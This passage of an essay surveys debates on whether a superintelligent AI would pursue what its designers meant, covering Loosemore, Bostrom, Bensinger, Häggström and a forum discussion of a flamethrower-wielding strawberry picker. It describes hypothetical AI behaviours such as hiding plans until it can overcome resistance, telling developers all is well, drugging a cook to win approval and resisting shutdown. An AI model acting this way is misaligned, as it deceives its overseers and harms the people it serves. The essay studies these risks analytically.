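Developers can supply another kind of correction, which does act on goals. They would see the appalled family and retrain the machine or switch it off. One of Loosemore's allies on the forum based a version of the childhood argument on this kind of correction. He argued that engineers who could miss faults like these would never be good enough to build a world-conquering machine. If Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, had burst into song in the middle of a question, it would have lost at *Jeopardy!*. A critic replied that the people who built the Chernobyl power station were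 clever enough to build a reactor but still didn't make it safe.

Developers would have noticed Watson's singing in the first rehearsal, but they may not notice a bad goal so early, because what a machine does depends on its means as well as its goal. Another forum reader described a robot that has to fetch a banana from behind some guards as quickly as it can. With no special equipment, it persuades the guards, or buys the banana if somebody has given it money. With a teleporter, it goes straight to the banana. With a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. The goal is the same in each case, but developers who had only seen the robot persuade or pay would have had no reason to correct it. Likewise, a drip machine that has no drips might spend its early development telling jokes and playing people their favourite songs.

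The childhood argument works much better when a machine has to interpret its own goal. The ally who mentioned Watson gave the example of a machine told to build a hotel. The instruction doesn't specify whether the hotel should be a few nanometres across or reach into orbit, so the machine has to fill in the details from what it knows about hotels. If it uses the same abilities for this as for everything else, then a machine that gets "hotel" absurdly wrong will probably get other things absurdly wrong too, and it won't achieve much. The argument therefore has force against a machine that misreads an instruction, but not against one whose scoring rule was fixed before it could read.

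### Why he thought such machines harmless

Later in the discussion, Loosemore conceded that with certain kinds of planning mechanism "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" that his opponents described. He wasn't worried, because he thought those mechanisms wandered at random and would produce incoherent behaviour all the time, so a machine built on one would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity.

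Loosemore ultimately accepted that somebody could build a planner that behaves like the Nanny, but he used the childhood argument to deny that it could become powerful. "Random" is also the wrong word for the machine in the scenarios. The banana robot's behaviour looks erratic only to someone who thinks it cares about the guards, and anyone who knew its actual scoring rule could predict it quite well.

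In the longer essay, Loosemore also claims that logic-based design "just does not work" and was the reason general AI had not arrived after nearly sixty years of research. So far he has been right that logic is not the route to capable machines, since neural networks have taken over the field. But that doesn't settle the dispute about goals, because a neural network can also have a fixed score, as in LeCun's design.

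A machine can also do harm without outsmarting humanity. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, shared Loosemore's view that superintelligent machines were a distraction, but he worried more about stupid ones. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2016) argued that machines that are "too dumb" threaten individual people, though not humanity as a whole. For example, a Nanny that never got beyond a single hospital ward could still put the patients there on a dopamine drip.

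### Would it repair itself?

Loosemore also makes a more optimistic argument. Anyone close to building a human-level machine on the logical pattern would have the machine help redesign itself. Long before it had access to any dopamine, it would report that its reasoning engine contained an irreconcilable contradiction. It would then recommend a swarm relaxation design, in which a large number of weak constraints influence every decision. It would recommend this because it predicted that it would become less stable without the change, not because of human values. As a side effect, the checking code would make the final decision.

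Loosemore became more cautious about this claim over time. In the abstract of the symposium paper, the machine "immediately" detects the contradiction and modifies itself "to make itself safe". In the 2015 abstract, it becomes less unstable and "(probably) safer".

The argument works only if the machine contains a contradiction it can find, and a compelled machine doesn't. If it found some other flaw, it would still have no more reason to change its goal than the B001 program had, and the repaired Nanny would just make fewer mistakes with the drips. One forum critic illustrated this by reversing the usual story. Somebody designs a killer robot but gets a sign wrong in the code, and the robot turns out as peaceful as Gandhi. Few people would expect it to see the error and start shooting, however often its makers told it that it was supposed to destroy the village.

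Loosemore's predictions are also hard to reconcile. In the symposium paper, a machine bound by the Doctrine declares itself "logically bankrupt" on its first day and blows a fuse. In the longer essay, the contradiction paralyses the machine before it becomes intelligent enough to be a threat. Yet in both texts, the same kind of machine can also analyse its own architecture and recommend a better one. The contradiction has not crippled a machine that can do such impressive engineering, so the claim that it could never become dangerous loses much of its support.

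A more modest version of the argument survives. Developers could ask a machine, while it is still weak, whether its goal code matches what they meant. A machine with enough background knowledge would know that it doesn't, and if it said so, the developers could fix the code themselves. The machine wouldn't have to want a different goal, but it would have to answer honestly. A machine that scores every action, including what it says to its developers, by future pleasure might score higher by telling them that all is well.

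### Sea slugs and the meaning of "intelligence"

Another forum reader thought Loosemore's whole argument sounded like the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. In the standard example, a man claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears of one who does, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. The reader suspected that if an AI did cause a catastrophe, Loosemore would similarly say that it had not been a true AI.

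Loosemore answered with a story about a sea slug. Person A says that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, and Person B says that no true sea slug would do that. B has committed no fallacy, because there are good independent reasons to think sea slugs can't bite through bone. This one had a mouth made of mucus and was too small to get around the leg. Loosemore said that he had likewise examined what the imagined superintelligence would have to be like and found it incapable of what the scenarios required.

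Loosemore was right about the fallacy, since it is fair to say that something is impossible for a certain kind of creature if the reasons are good. But people know what sea slugs can do from observing them, and nobody had a logic-based machine of human-level ability to observe. Loosemore had to rely instead on his arguments about the contradiction and the machine's development, so the sea-slug answer can be no stronger than those arguments.

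Loosemore thought his opponents were the ones playing with definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, had collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this measure, a Nanny that could put the whole world on a drip despite all resistance would be extremely intelligent, because the definition doesn't require the goal to be sensible. Loosemore called this another sleight of hand. He argued that a definition of intelligence should start from what seven billion human beings already do, and that a more rigorous definition is an improvement only if it clarifies the ordinary one.

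Loosemore may well be right about the word "intelligent". Most people would hesitate to apply it to the Nanny, and a measure that ranks the Nanny above every human leaves out something they care about. But calling the machine stupid would not help the people on the drip. One forum participant proposed replacing "superintelligent" with two words: "superclever" for skill at reaching goals and "superwise" for good sense about which goals to have. Everyone could then agree that the Nanny is not superwise, but they would still disagree about whether anyone could build a machine that was superclever without being superwise, and neither side can settle that by definition.

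Loosemore had compared complaints like the Scotsman problem to those of people who dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity without following the argument. The reader who had raised that problem pointed out that Einstein had predicted what the universe would look like if there were a maximum speed, and asked the more useful question of what it would look like if Loosemore were wrong. Loosemore didn't answer directly, but his argument implies that there would be capable systems that could accurately report, in advance, that a plan went against what people had asked for, and that carried it out anyway without getting worse at everything else.

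## The wish-granting genie: knowing what was meant without wanting it

A machine that knows what people meant and does something else resembles the wish-granting genie of folklore. Writers on AI risk have used the genie to make two arguments. One is about how much an ordinary wish leaves out, and the other is about whether a genie that understood a wish perfectly would have any reason to grant it as the wisher meant.

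### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, described an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The owner can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. With a 99 per cent chance of a reset after heads and a 1 per cent chance after tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, the chance of ending up in a future s is proportional to

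P(s) × (1 − r(s))

where P(s) is the chance of that future without the Pump and r(s) is its reset probability.

In Yudkowsky's story, the owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The Pump does not take instructions in English. He holds up a photograph of her so that its scanners can find her, and he makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. Some invented numbers show how this could happen:

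| Future | Chance without the Pump | Chance of no reset | Chance with the Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 98.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| A firefighter carries her to the street | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.0% |
| The explosion throws her much further | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 90.1% |

The explosion starts out ten times less likely than the rescue and ends up ten times more likely, because it moves her further.

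The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the owner presses it. Before he can reach the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. The button has the same weakness as programmers' approval when approval is part of a score, because it goes unpressed whether the owner is content or dead.

If he had ruled out explosions, his mother might instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. He would have to add that he wants her alive, unburned and not traumatised, and then say how much harm to other people, or to the family dog, would be acceptable in exchange. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." People overlook how much they have left out because a plan like blowing up the building never occurs to them. Yudkowsky compared them to biologists who expected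 that selecting groups of animals for low numbers would lead the animals to restrain their breeding, when in laboratory experiments it led to cannibalism.

The Pump has no background knowledge, because physics supplies the probabilities and the time machine does the searching. It is therefore a poor answer to the "dumb superintelligence" objection, which is about machines that become powerful by learning how the world works. Yudkowsky never meant it as one. In a note he added in May 2024, he complained that people were citing the story as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that his point was how much information it takes to specify those values, which matters for the goals a machine must have, not for what it can predict.

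### A genie that understands

In a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", partly a reply to Loosemore, Rob Bensinger describes a genie that fully understands the wish. The narrator summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence would not be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody built this one to hate him. The remaining possibility is that it understood what he meant and didn't care.

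Bensinger's argument starts from the difference between knowing what people value and having those values as a goal. A superintelligence would understand what people value, probably better than they do themselves. But that understanding would not make it pursue those values, and its goal may be something else entirely.

Bensinger argued that programmers can't simply tell the machine to act on its understanding of what they meant, because they have to choose a goal before the superintelligence exists. They write a much simpler first version, which then improves itself or designs its successors, and they have to give this version a goal while neither they nor it can say exactly what human values are. Each later version judges possible changes to itself by the goal it already has. When one of them understands what the programmers should have written, it uses that knowledge to pursue the goal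 they did write.

The programmers might try to get around this with an instruction such as "when you are wise enough to know what we really want, replace this goal with that one". But they would have to write the instruction in code, and the first version of the machine would not understand what "what we really want" refers to. They would need a stand-in that the machine could recognise, such as "whatever we approve when asked". The mature machine would know that this was only a stand-in, but it could still satisfy it by altering the people it asked.

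Bensinger distinguished three ways to build a machine that does what people want. Programmers could solve the problem of meaning in general, so that the machine can work out what any instruction means, and then tell it to satisfy their preferences. They could solve the problem of preference in general and build a machine that discovers what people prefer and acts on it. Or they could work out human preferences themselves and write them in directly. Loosemore's objection makes the first approach seem to need almost no extra work, since a superintelligence will understand language anyway.

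Bensinger doubted this for several reasons. Meaning might turn out to be thousands of unrelated problems with no common solution. A machine may already need a theory of wanting to interpret a sentence about what somebody wants, in which case solving the problem of meaning would include solving the problem of preference. Language could even be harder than preference, because it evolved more recently and may vary more from person to person. Bensinger offered these only as guesses about how hard language would be for machines.

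Another of his reasons holds even if a machine interprets commands perfectly, because it would still have a great deal of freedom in how it carries them out. Someone who asks for a headache to be cured assumes that the patient should survive, that the cure should not bankrupt the family, and much else that they would never think to say. A machine that cares about those things for their own sake will respect them, but one that cares only about fulfilling commands will respect them only to the extent that they are covered by its definition of "fulfilling", which the programmers had to write early on.

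The argument from the order of construction assumes that a system comes to understand human wishes well only after its goal can no longer be changed. If a fairly weak system understood them well while its developers could still change its goal, the developers could try to build the new goal out of that understanding. Language models make this a serious possibility, because they learn how people use words like "happiness" before anyone gives them a task. Somebody would still have to connect the system's understanding to its goal, but the developers would no longer have to describe human values from scratch.

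### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "perverse instantiation" for a plan that satisfies the literal goal but violates what the programmers intended. In his examples, a superintelligence told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles, and one told to make them happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom imagined a reader objecting that the machine would surely know nobody had meant this, and answered, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is to make people happy, he argued, so it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only as a means to that goal.

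An AI can still use its understanding of what was meant as a means to its own goal. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, an AI has the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it can only do this by behaving roughly as the sponsor intended, so it gives helpful answers, displays a delightful personality and makes money. The sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI becomes more capable. Then the AI becomes intelligent enough to think of the electrodes. If it is not yet powerful enough to overcome resistance, it may hide the idea until it is. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. It answers Loosemore's hope that a bad goal would become apparent during development, because a machine that understands its sponsor can predict which behaviour would get it shut down.

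A machine with a mistaken goal can still work well, unlike one with faulty arithmetic. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the machine to a satellite navigation device, which can direct a driver quite well to the wrong address but probably won't work at all if it is wired wrongly.

One member of the reading group proposed a goal that he thought had no perverse instantiation: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. He argued that if the machine can't understand "going on as usual", there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is a good point about a machine that receives its goal in English and interprets it using its knowledge of English. But if programmers have to write the goal in code, the second part is much harder to specify.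 A description of ten paperclips might take a few pages, while "going on as usual" covers nearly everything that people care about, which is the problem the owner of the Outcome Pump ran into.

Bostrom wrote that "computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," and that programmers would therefore have to define happiness in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Some readers, including Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought he was exaggerating the difficulty. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) counted the belief that ethical behaviour would be especially hard to implement among the flaws in Bostrom's analysis.

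### Why would its reflection stop short of its goal?

Bostrom generalised the genie's indifference into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal could be paired with almost any degree of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) accepted the thesis but denied that it could support a prediction of catastrophe. They reduced the argument for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" meant something different in each. The second premise is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. But a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control,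 and creatures with general intelligence, such as people, can reflect on their goals and revise them.

A chess program, however strong, evaluates only what is on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it runs on electricity, that its opponent has weaknesses and that somebody might turn it off. Müller and Cannon called this widening the frame. They compared a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They asked why a machine that can widen its frame far enough to threaten humanity would stop before considering whether winning at chess is worth it.

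Müller and Cannon illustrated this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. According to people who worry about existential risk, it might think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet those people apparently don't expect it to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing a human because that hurts them. Müller and Cannon found it arbitrary to expect the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

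It is less arbitrary than it looks, because AlphaGo+++ could have every thought on both lists and, like the kitchen robot, act only on those that are relevant to its score. Being turned off would make it lose games, whereas hurting somebody might not.

The mathematician Olle Häggström gave a similar answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He distinguished being able to consider an idea from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to accept it. He then argued that if the machine judges outcomes only by Go victories, "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for it, other things being equal, because the deaths would not make it lose any games. This makes the machine sound as if it had misunderstood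 the sentence. In his other, better version, somebody points out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's pleasure, and the machine agrees but replies that it cares about Go.

Müller and Cannon considered four ways in which reflection might fail to save people. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, able to but never do so, reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. They replied that human beings reflect, revise and act. Häggström agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but expected it rarely to revise that goal. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips compares that goal with preserving ecosystems. While it is still deciding, it can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from adopting each, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has.

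His exceptions fit this pattern. In one, a more powerful AI captures the machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor will destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses, but will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if it agrees. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

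The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not recognise a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something better. He later admitted that this reply was partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which his opponents doubted.

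Häggström thought that reflection could change the machine's goal without help from the programmers only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there is an objective morality, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He was sceptical of it but did not claim to have refuted it. He also noted that people might not be safe even if it were true. If the objectively right thing were to maximise pleasure, a moral superintelligence might convert human bodies into something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

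Müller and Cannon considered that a machine might see what is right without being motivated by it, but they treated this as an extra assumption that their opponents had to defend. Their own position seems to need at least as much defence. People revise their goals, which shows that some minds can, but they may do so because evolution gave them many competing motives and no single goal by which to judge everything. Müller and Cannon have to assume something like a shared design, in which a good enough argument can lead the machine to replace its goal, while Häggström has to assume a separated design, in which the machine judges every proposed replacement by its current goal. An engineer might build either kind, and calling a machine's intelligence "general" does not tell us which kind it will be. Müller and Cannon partly conceded this when they suggested that notions of intelligence form a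 continuum and that technical designs might find a "middle way". They also warned that a highly capable but purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

### Goals that are unfinished

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, doubted that a complex goal could be stored separately from knowledge. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he agreed with Bostrom that programmers could not write out a complex goal in advance, and added that this applies even to paperclips. Does a staple count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it snaps at the first use? What about a perfectly good clip that will never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into clips? If only useful clips count, the machine has to leave some people alive to use them. These questions need answers before the machine can use "maximise paperclips"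 to rank plans, and Petersen concluded that a superintelligence would have to learn the answers.

Petersen saw that the idea of learning a final goal is puzzling. If a machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, it has merely changed its goal at random. Petersen answered that people often begin with a vague aim and gradually make it more specific, as Ebenezer Scrooge does when he discovers that warmth suits him better than money. They are guided by coherence, the attempt to make all their beliefs and aims fit together, which Petersen thought too formal to count as a goal itself.

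A proposal for value learning that Bostrom discusses shows how a machine might do something similar. The machine considers many possible goals, each with its own utility function Uᵢ, and scores a future by their weighted average:

U(s) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ is the right goal) × Uᵢ(s)

Suppose the machine assigns a 70 per cent probability to the view that only useful clips count, and 30 per cent to the view that anything with the right shape counts. It can make a million useful clips and leave the world alone, which scores a million on either view. Or it can turn the planet into 10¹⁵ useless clips, which scores nothing on the first view and 10¹⁵ on the second, an average of 3 × 10¹⁴ once weighted by probability. If it maximises this average, it will make the useless clips unless it assigns at least 99.9999999 per cent probability to the first view, so understanding what people probably meant by "paperclip"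 is not enough. Its designers could prevent this by putting the rival goals on a common scale, so that the goal with the largest numbers does not dominate the average. Petersen acknowledged that the proposal leaves open how programmers could specify the test for which goal is right.

He then argued that coherence would lead the machine to its designers' intentions. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen borrowed the example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save money, she books surgery without anaesthetic for a Tuesday, but she knows she will care when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the machine will want both to share its goals. Petersen's own addition was to apply the same reasoning to predecessors. The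 machine's designers are its predecessors, and if it is still working out its goal, it will ask why they wanted paperclips. Their goals overlap with everybody else's, and he thought that making them all cohere would amount to ethical reasoning.

The backward step is the weakest part of this argument. A paperclip machine has good reason to make its successors want paperclips, because it will get more of them, but deferring to its designers may get it fewer. Similarly, a woman whose parents raised her to take over the family business may understand exactly what they intended and still become a dentist. If the machine is unsure of its goal, its designers' intentions could help it decide, but only if its way of deciding gives them weight. Otherwise it could consult a dictionary about whether tiny clips count, or adopt whichever answer is easiest to satisfy. Programmers would have to build in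 the right way of deciding at the start, which brings back Bensinger's problem about the order of construction.

Still, Petersen showed that Bensinger's and Bostrom's arguments depend on the genie having a complete goal that, like the B001 program's, leaves nothing to interpret. If the goal has gaps, the genie must fill them somehow, and it could use its knowledge of what people meant. Petersen has to assume both that the gaps exist and that the machine fills them by looking for coherence with other people's aims. He allowed that a simple enough goal, such as maximising the number of objects of one exact alloy, shape and size, might have no gaps, and that people would then be "in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

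### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as if it made hostile AI likely. The genie argument can be misused in the same way. It shows that a mind could understand a wish completely and not care about it, which is enough to refute the claim that understanding guarantees obedience. But the orthogonality thesis allows an intelligent machine almost any goal, including granting wishes as people mean them, so a genie that does this is just as possible as Bensinger's.

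Claims about which kind of machine people will build need other evidence. Bensinger gave three reasons for pessimism. Far more people were working on making machines intelligent than on making them benevolent. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, so even short-sighted developers have a reason to pursue it. A machine can also learn to reason better by checking its predictions against the world, whereas it is much harder to set up a process that rewards it for better answers to ethical questions. These forecasts about research and training could be wrong even if the genie argument is sound. Häggström, who defended the argument in full, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent.

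## Strawberries and a flamethrower: where background knowledge enters a plan

Whether anyone would build a genie that ignores what it knows depends on how engineers design planners. Commenters on the forum LessWrong took up that question in May 2015 while discussing Loosemore's essay. One reader had suggested that Loosemore was really objecting to rigid goals, and added that flexible goals would be dangerous too, because nobody could tell what they would become after enough rewriting. Loosemore replied that he meant something else, and made up a small example to explain it.

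A superintelligent gardening machine has the goal of picking some strawberries from the garden. Its planner concludes with complete certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The machine predicts that the strawberries will reach the kitchen as smears of charcoal. It has background knowledge about everything, including strawberries, and it can hear people in the kitchen protesting. Loosemore suggested that a machine in this position could go into a safe mode. The machine he found ludicrous, and to which he attached his Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, has no safe mode. It lights the flamethrower even though it understands that its programming is bad and that the strawberries will burn.

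### How a flamethrower gets into a plan

Loosemore blamed the machine's goal unpacking, its way of breaking a goal down into steps. To get strawberries into the kitchen, the machine must first take them off the plants, which means breaking the stalks. It could do that with fingers, shears or fire. Anyone who asks for strawberries means strawberries that people can eat, but the subgoal "break the stalks" doesn't include that condition. Unless something restores the condition, fire satisfies the subgoal as well as fingers do.

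The machine could use background knowledge to restore the missing condition, "fit to eat", at several points. It could add the condition when it first reads the goal statement, attach it to every subgoal, or compare its predicted result with the original request. Loosemore's machine has already predicted that the plan will produce charcoal, so it has the information for that comparison.

The commenter Vaniver complained that the story never explains why the machine would choose the flamethrower. Even if the goal were only to separate the strawberries from the plants and put them in the kitchen, fire would have no obvious advantage over picking. The dopamine drip and the molecular smiley faces, by contrast, produce more pleasure and more smiles than any ordinary plan. Vaniver doubted that people would get the right intuitions about a surprisingly clever machine from an example that didn't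 look clever.

Loosemore admitted that he had made up the example in a hurry, but he didn't think the details mattered. He said that if he had listed everything silly about the drip, Muehlhauser would have replied that the drip only stood for some twisted line of reasoning that was hard to rule out.

Why a planner ranks the flamethrower first matters more than Loosemore allowed. If its search has gone wrong, it will make similar mistakes elsewhere, and he could fairly say that it would never become very capable. But if the flamethrower really does score highest, the search has worked correctly, and his argument about a machine's early development is much weaker.

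### A measure of wrongness

In Vaniver's continuation of the story, the machine announces that it is warming up the flamethrower, and the cook shouts at it to stop and says the order should have been more specific. A machine built to execute tasks can understand that the cook has made a terrible mistake and still execute the task. If its designers built it to find out what the cook wants and do that, the shout is useful information. Such a machine might not even need the shout, because it could work out from what it knows about kitchens that strawberries there go into food and that cooks generally want them fresh.

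But Vaniver argued that a planner's guess about the cook's motives affects its plan only if it is designed to work that way, and by default it isn't. To classify the flamethrower plan as wrong, the machine needs some measure of wrongness. If that measure is whether the plan completes the task, the plan may be acceptable.

Loosemore replied that the machine already had a measure. He described all its background knowledge about strawberries as "screaming" that the plan was inconsistent with the goal statement, as were the people in the kitchen. Against that much evidence, he argued, it was insignificant that the plan would complete the task. The machine needed only to check whether the plan was broadly consistent with its widest understanding of the concepts in the goal statement. He added that taking context into account was "the bread and butter of a superintelligence".

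Both men had a point, because a measure can exist inside a machine without affecting what it does. Vaniver argued that if a machine reports a conflict whenever its goal statement clashes with its model of the world, as Loosemore expected, some part of its code must compare the two. Programmers could probably write such code, but somebody would have to work out how. Vaniver also imagined a machine that reads its own code and finds that it must maximise a function called "programmersSatisfied". Loosemore would expect it to notice that maximising this function won't satisfy the programmers. Vaniver thought it more likely to ignore the name, or to conclude that the programmers had told it exactly what would satisfy them.

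Another commenter asked what was logically wrong with burning strawberries off a plant. Facts about how people normally use strawberries don't affect a machine's plans, this commenter wrote, until somebody programs it to take them into account. And a machine that rejected every plan in conflict with what it knew might refuse to help cure ageing, because immortality contradicts everything it knows about death. This is a serious problem for the half of Loosemore's measure that relies on background knowledge. Such knowledge records what usually happens, and most plans people would want from a superintelligence are unusual. The other half, people's protests, is a better guide, since far fewer people would protest if a machine were about to cure ageing.

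### Four planners with the same knowledge

The example is easily repaired so that the flamethrower gets the highest score. Suppose the machine scores each plan by how many strawberries it gets off the plants and into the kitchen within an hour, whatever their condition. Picking by hand delivers 60. Cutting whole stems with shears delivers 80, though some arrive bruised or unripe. The flamethrower delivers 100 because it clears the beds in a minute, leaving plenty of time to sweep up the berries. The machine also estimates how likely each result is to satisfy the cook.

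Four planners can use these numbers in different ways. The literal planner ranks plans by the number of strawberries alone. A planner with a penalty calculates

score = strawberries − λ × (1 − q)

where q is the probability that the cook is satisfied and λ is the size of the penalty. A planner with a veto first throws out any plan with q below 0.5 and then counts strawberries. The last planner scores plans by the intended goal, which here means ranking them by q.

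| Way of picking | Literal score | Probability that the cook is satisfied (q) | Score with a penalty of λ = 50 | Score after a veto below 0.5 | Score on the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 0.95 | 57.5 | 60 | 0.95 |
| With shears | 80 | 0.70 | 65 | 80 | 0.70 |
| With a flamethrower | 100 | 0.01 | 50.5 | vetoed | 0.01 |
| Plan chosen | flamethrower | – | shears | shears | by hand |

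All four planners have the same knowledge, and the literal planner assigns the same probability as the others to the cook being furious. A penalty λ for angering the cook rules out the flamethrower only if it is large enough. The flamethrower scores lower than the shears when 100 − 0.99λ is less than 80 − 0.30λ, which happens once λ passes about 29. The shears score lower than picking by hand once λ passes 80. With a penalty of 20, the planner still chooses the flamethrower, which scores 80.2 points against 74 for the shears, even though both scores fully include the penalty.

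The penalty also has to grow with the machine's power. If the flamethrower could clear the neighbours' gardens as well and deliver 1,000 strawberries, λ would have to exceed 1,000 before the flamethrower lost, and picking by hand would then win. The veto would still work, because a plan that fails the check is rejected however many strawberries it would deliver. However, the designers have to choose the threshold well. A threshold of 0.5 allows the shears, which leave a 30 per cent chance of an unhappy cook, while 0.96 rejects all three plans, so the machine delivers no strawberries.

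Loosemore's sanity check works like this veto, and he thought it unfair to object that designers might leave it out. The scenarios he was attacking were supposed to be about designers who had done their best to build a friendly machine, so any obvious fix should count as already in place. Another participant answered that the scenarios were only illustrations. Designers can probably block any failure that somebody has described to them, but there may be many more that nobody has thought of.

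One such failure would defeat every planner in the table. Suppose the machine comes up with a fourth plan to use the flamethrower and put a drug in the cook's tea that makes charcoal taste delicious. This plan delivers 100 strawberries and has a 0.99 probability of satisfying the cook. It passes the veto, scores 99.5 with the penalty of 50, and beats picking by hand on the intended goal. The drug doesn't improve the plan's score for the literal planner, but that planner would burn the strawberries even without it.

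Vaniver warned that including the cook's wishes in the planning was harder than it looked, because a machine whose goals involve people's mental states could change those states directly. The mistake in the example is that q measures the probability that the cook will be satisfied afterwards. If q instead measured the probability that the cook would agree beforehand, after hearing an honest account of the entire plan, the drugged tea would score close to zero.

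In reply to another reader, Loosemore described a veto in which the machine does consult people beforehand. It first checks whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan forces something on them, the machine predicts how people will react and surveys a sample of them. At any hint of an objection, it surveys everyone, even if the planet has 100 billion people. If anyone objects, it doesn't force the plan on them. People can also reject a plan simply because even their best experts can't understand it.

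This would certainly stop the dopamine drip. One reader objected that it would stop almost everything else too, because somebody would veto every plan out of spite. The reader Loosemore was replying to had a deeper worry. The machine has to distinguish "giving choices" from "forcing", and it might draw that distinction as humans do in every familiar case but differently in a strange one. If it also searched for plans that people would approve once it had explained them, it might find explanations that manipulate people. Loosemore answered that a machine built in the right way would have the right concepts.

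### Cleverness and wisdom

Vaniver had suggested the words "superclever" and "superwise". Vaniver argued that a wise system has to work with concepts in their full context, but many extremely clever programs manipulate mathematical objects without taking context into account. They are useful only because people have carefully chosen the right objects for them. For example, some hospitals use software that designs radiation treatments from images of a tumour, and a doctor then checks the design. If the software optimises a slightly wrong function, patients do worse than they could have.

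Vaniver saw no contradiction in a superclever machine that misinterprets its makers, because nobody had claimed that the machine was wise. In Vaniver's view, MIRI assumed that software has only the wisdom its designers deliberately put in, and was trying to learn how to put wisdom in before somebody built a superclever machine without it.

Another participant replied that the radiation software was irrelevant because it couldn't outsmart anyone. This objection has some force, because to get past a determined cook, a machine has to understand what cooks want, what they fear and what they mean when they shout. That takes a great deal of what Vaniver called wisdom, so a machine that was only clever would probably not get far. But a machine can have wise concepts and use them only for prediction. The literal planner in the table also needs the column of probabilities, at least to predict when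 the cook will come running with a bucket of water.

Loosemore was interested in specific behaviour more than in which word people used for it. He wrote that a machine that habitually violated its own background knowledge would take the baby out to the compost heap while trying to make a move in postal chess, or try to cook eggs by making a table saw attachment in the workshop. Such a machine, he argued, would be too incompetent to impose its will on anything. He was surely right about that machine, but the flamethrower in the repaired example is different because it does deliver the most strawberries, whereas taking the baby to the compost heap doesn't win a game of chess.

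### Two architectures

A third participant thought that Vaniver and Loosemore were talking past each other. Vaniver assumed that the machine would keep its goal separate from its knowledge of people (a separated design, in the terms used here), so he asked what extra component would apply that knowledge to the goal. Loosemore assumed a uniform machine (a shared design), so he asked what extra component would prevent it from noticing the contradiction. Each man's conclusion followed from his assumption, which he thought too obvious to mention.

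Vaniver more or less accepted this. Vaniver wrote that it is hard to see where the risk would come from if the same software both understands human values and carries out plans, but that there is a risk if different software does the two jobs. The third participant thought using the same software for both was the natural design. They compared walling off the goal to building a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button on the dashboard, which is possible but takes extra work for no benefit. Somebody replied that connecting the goal to the machine's knowledge would not be enough, because the labels in the goal would also have to mean what people mean by them.

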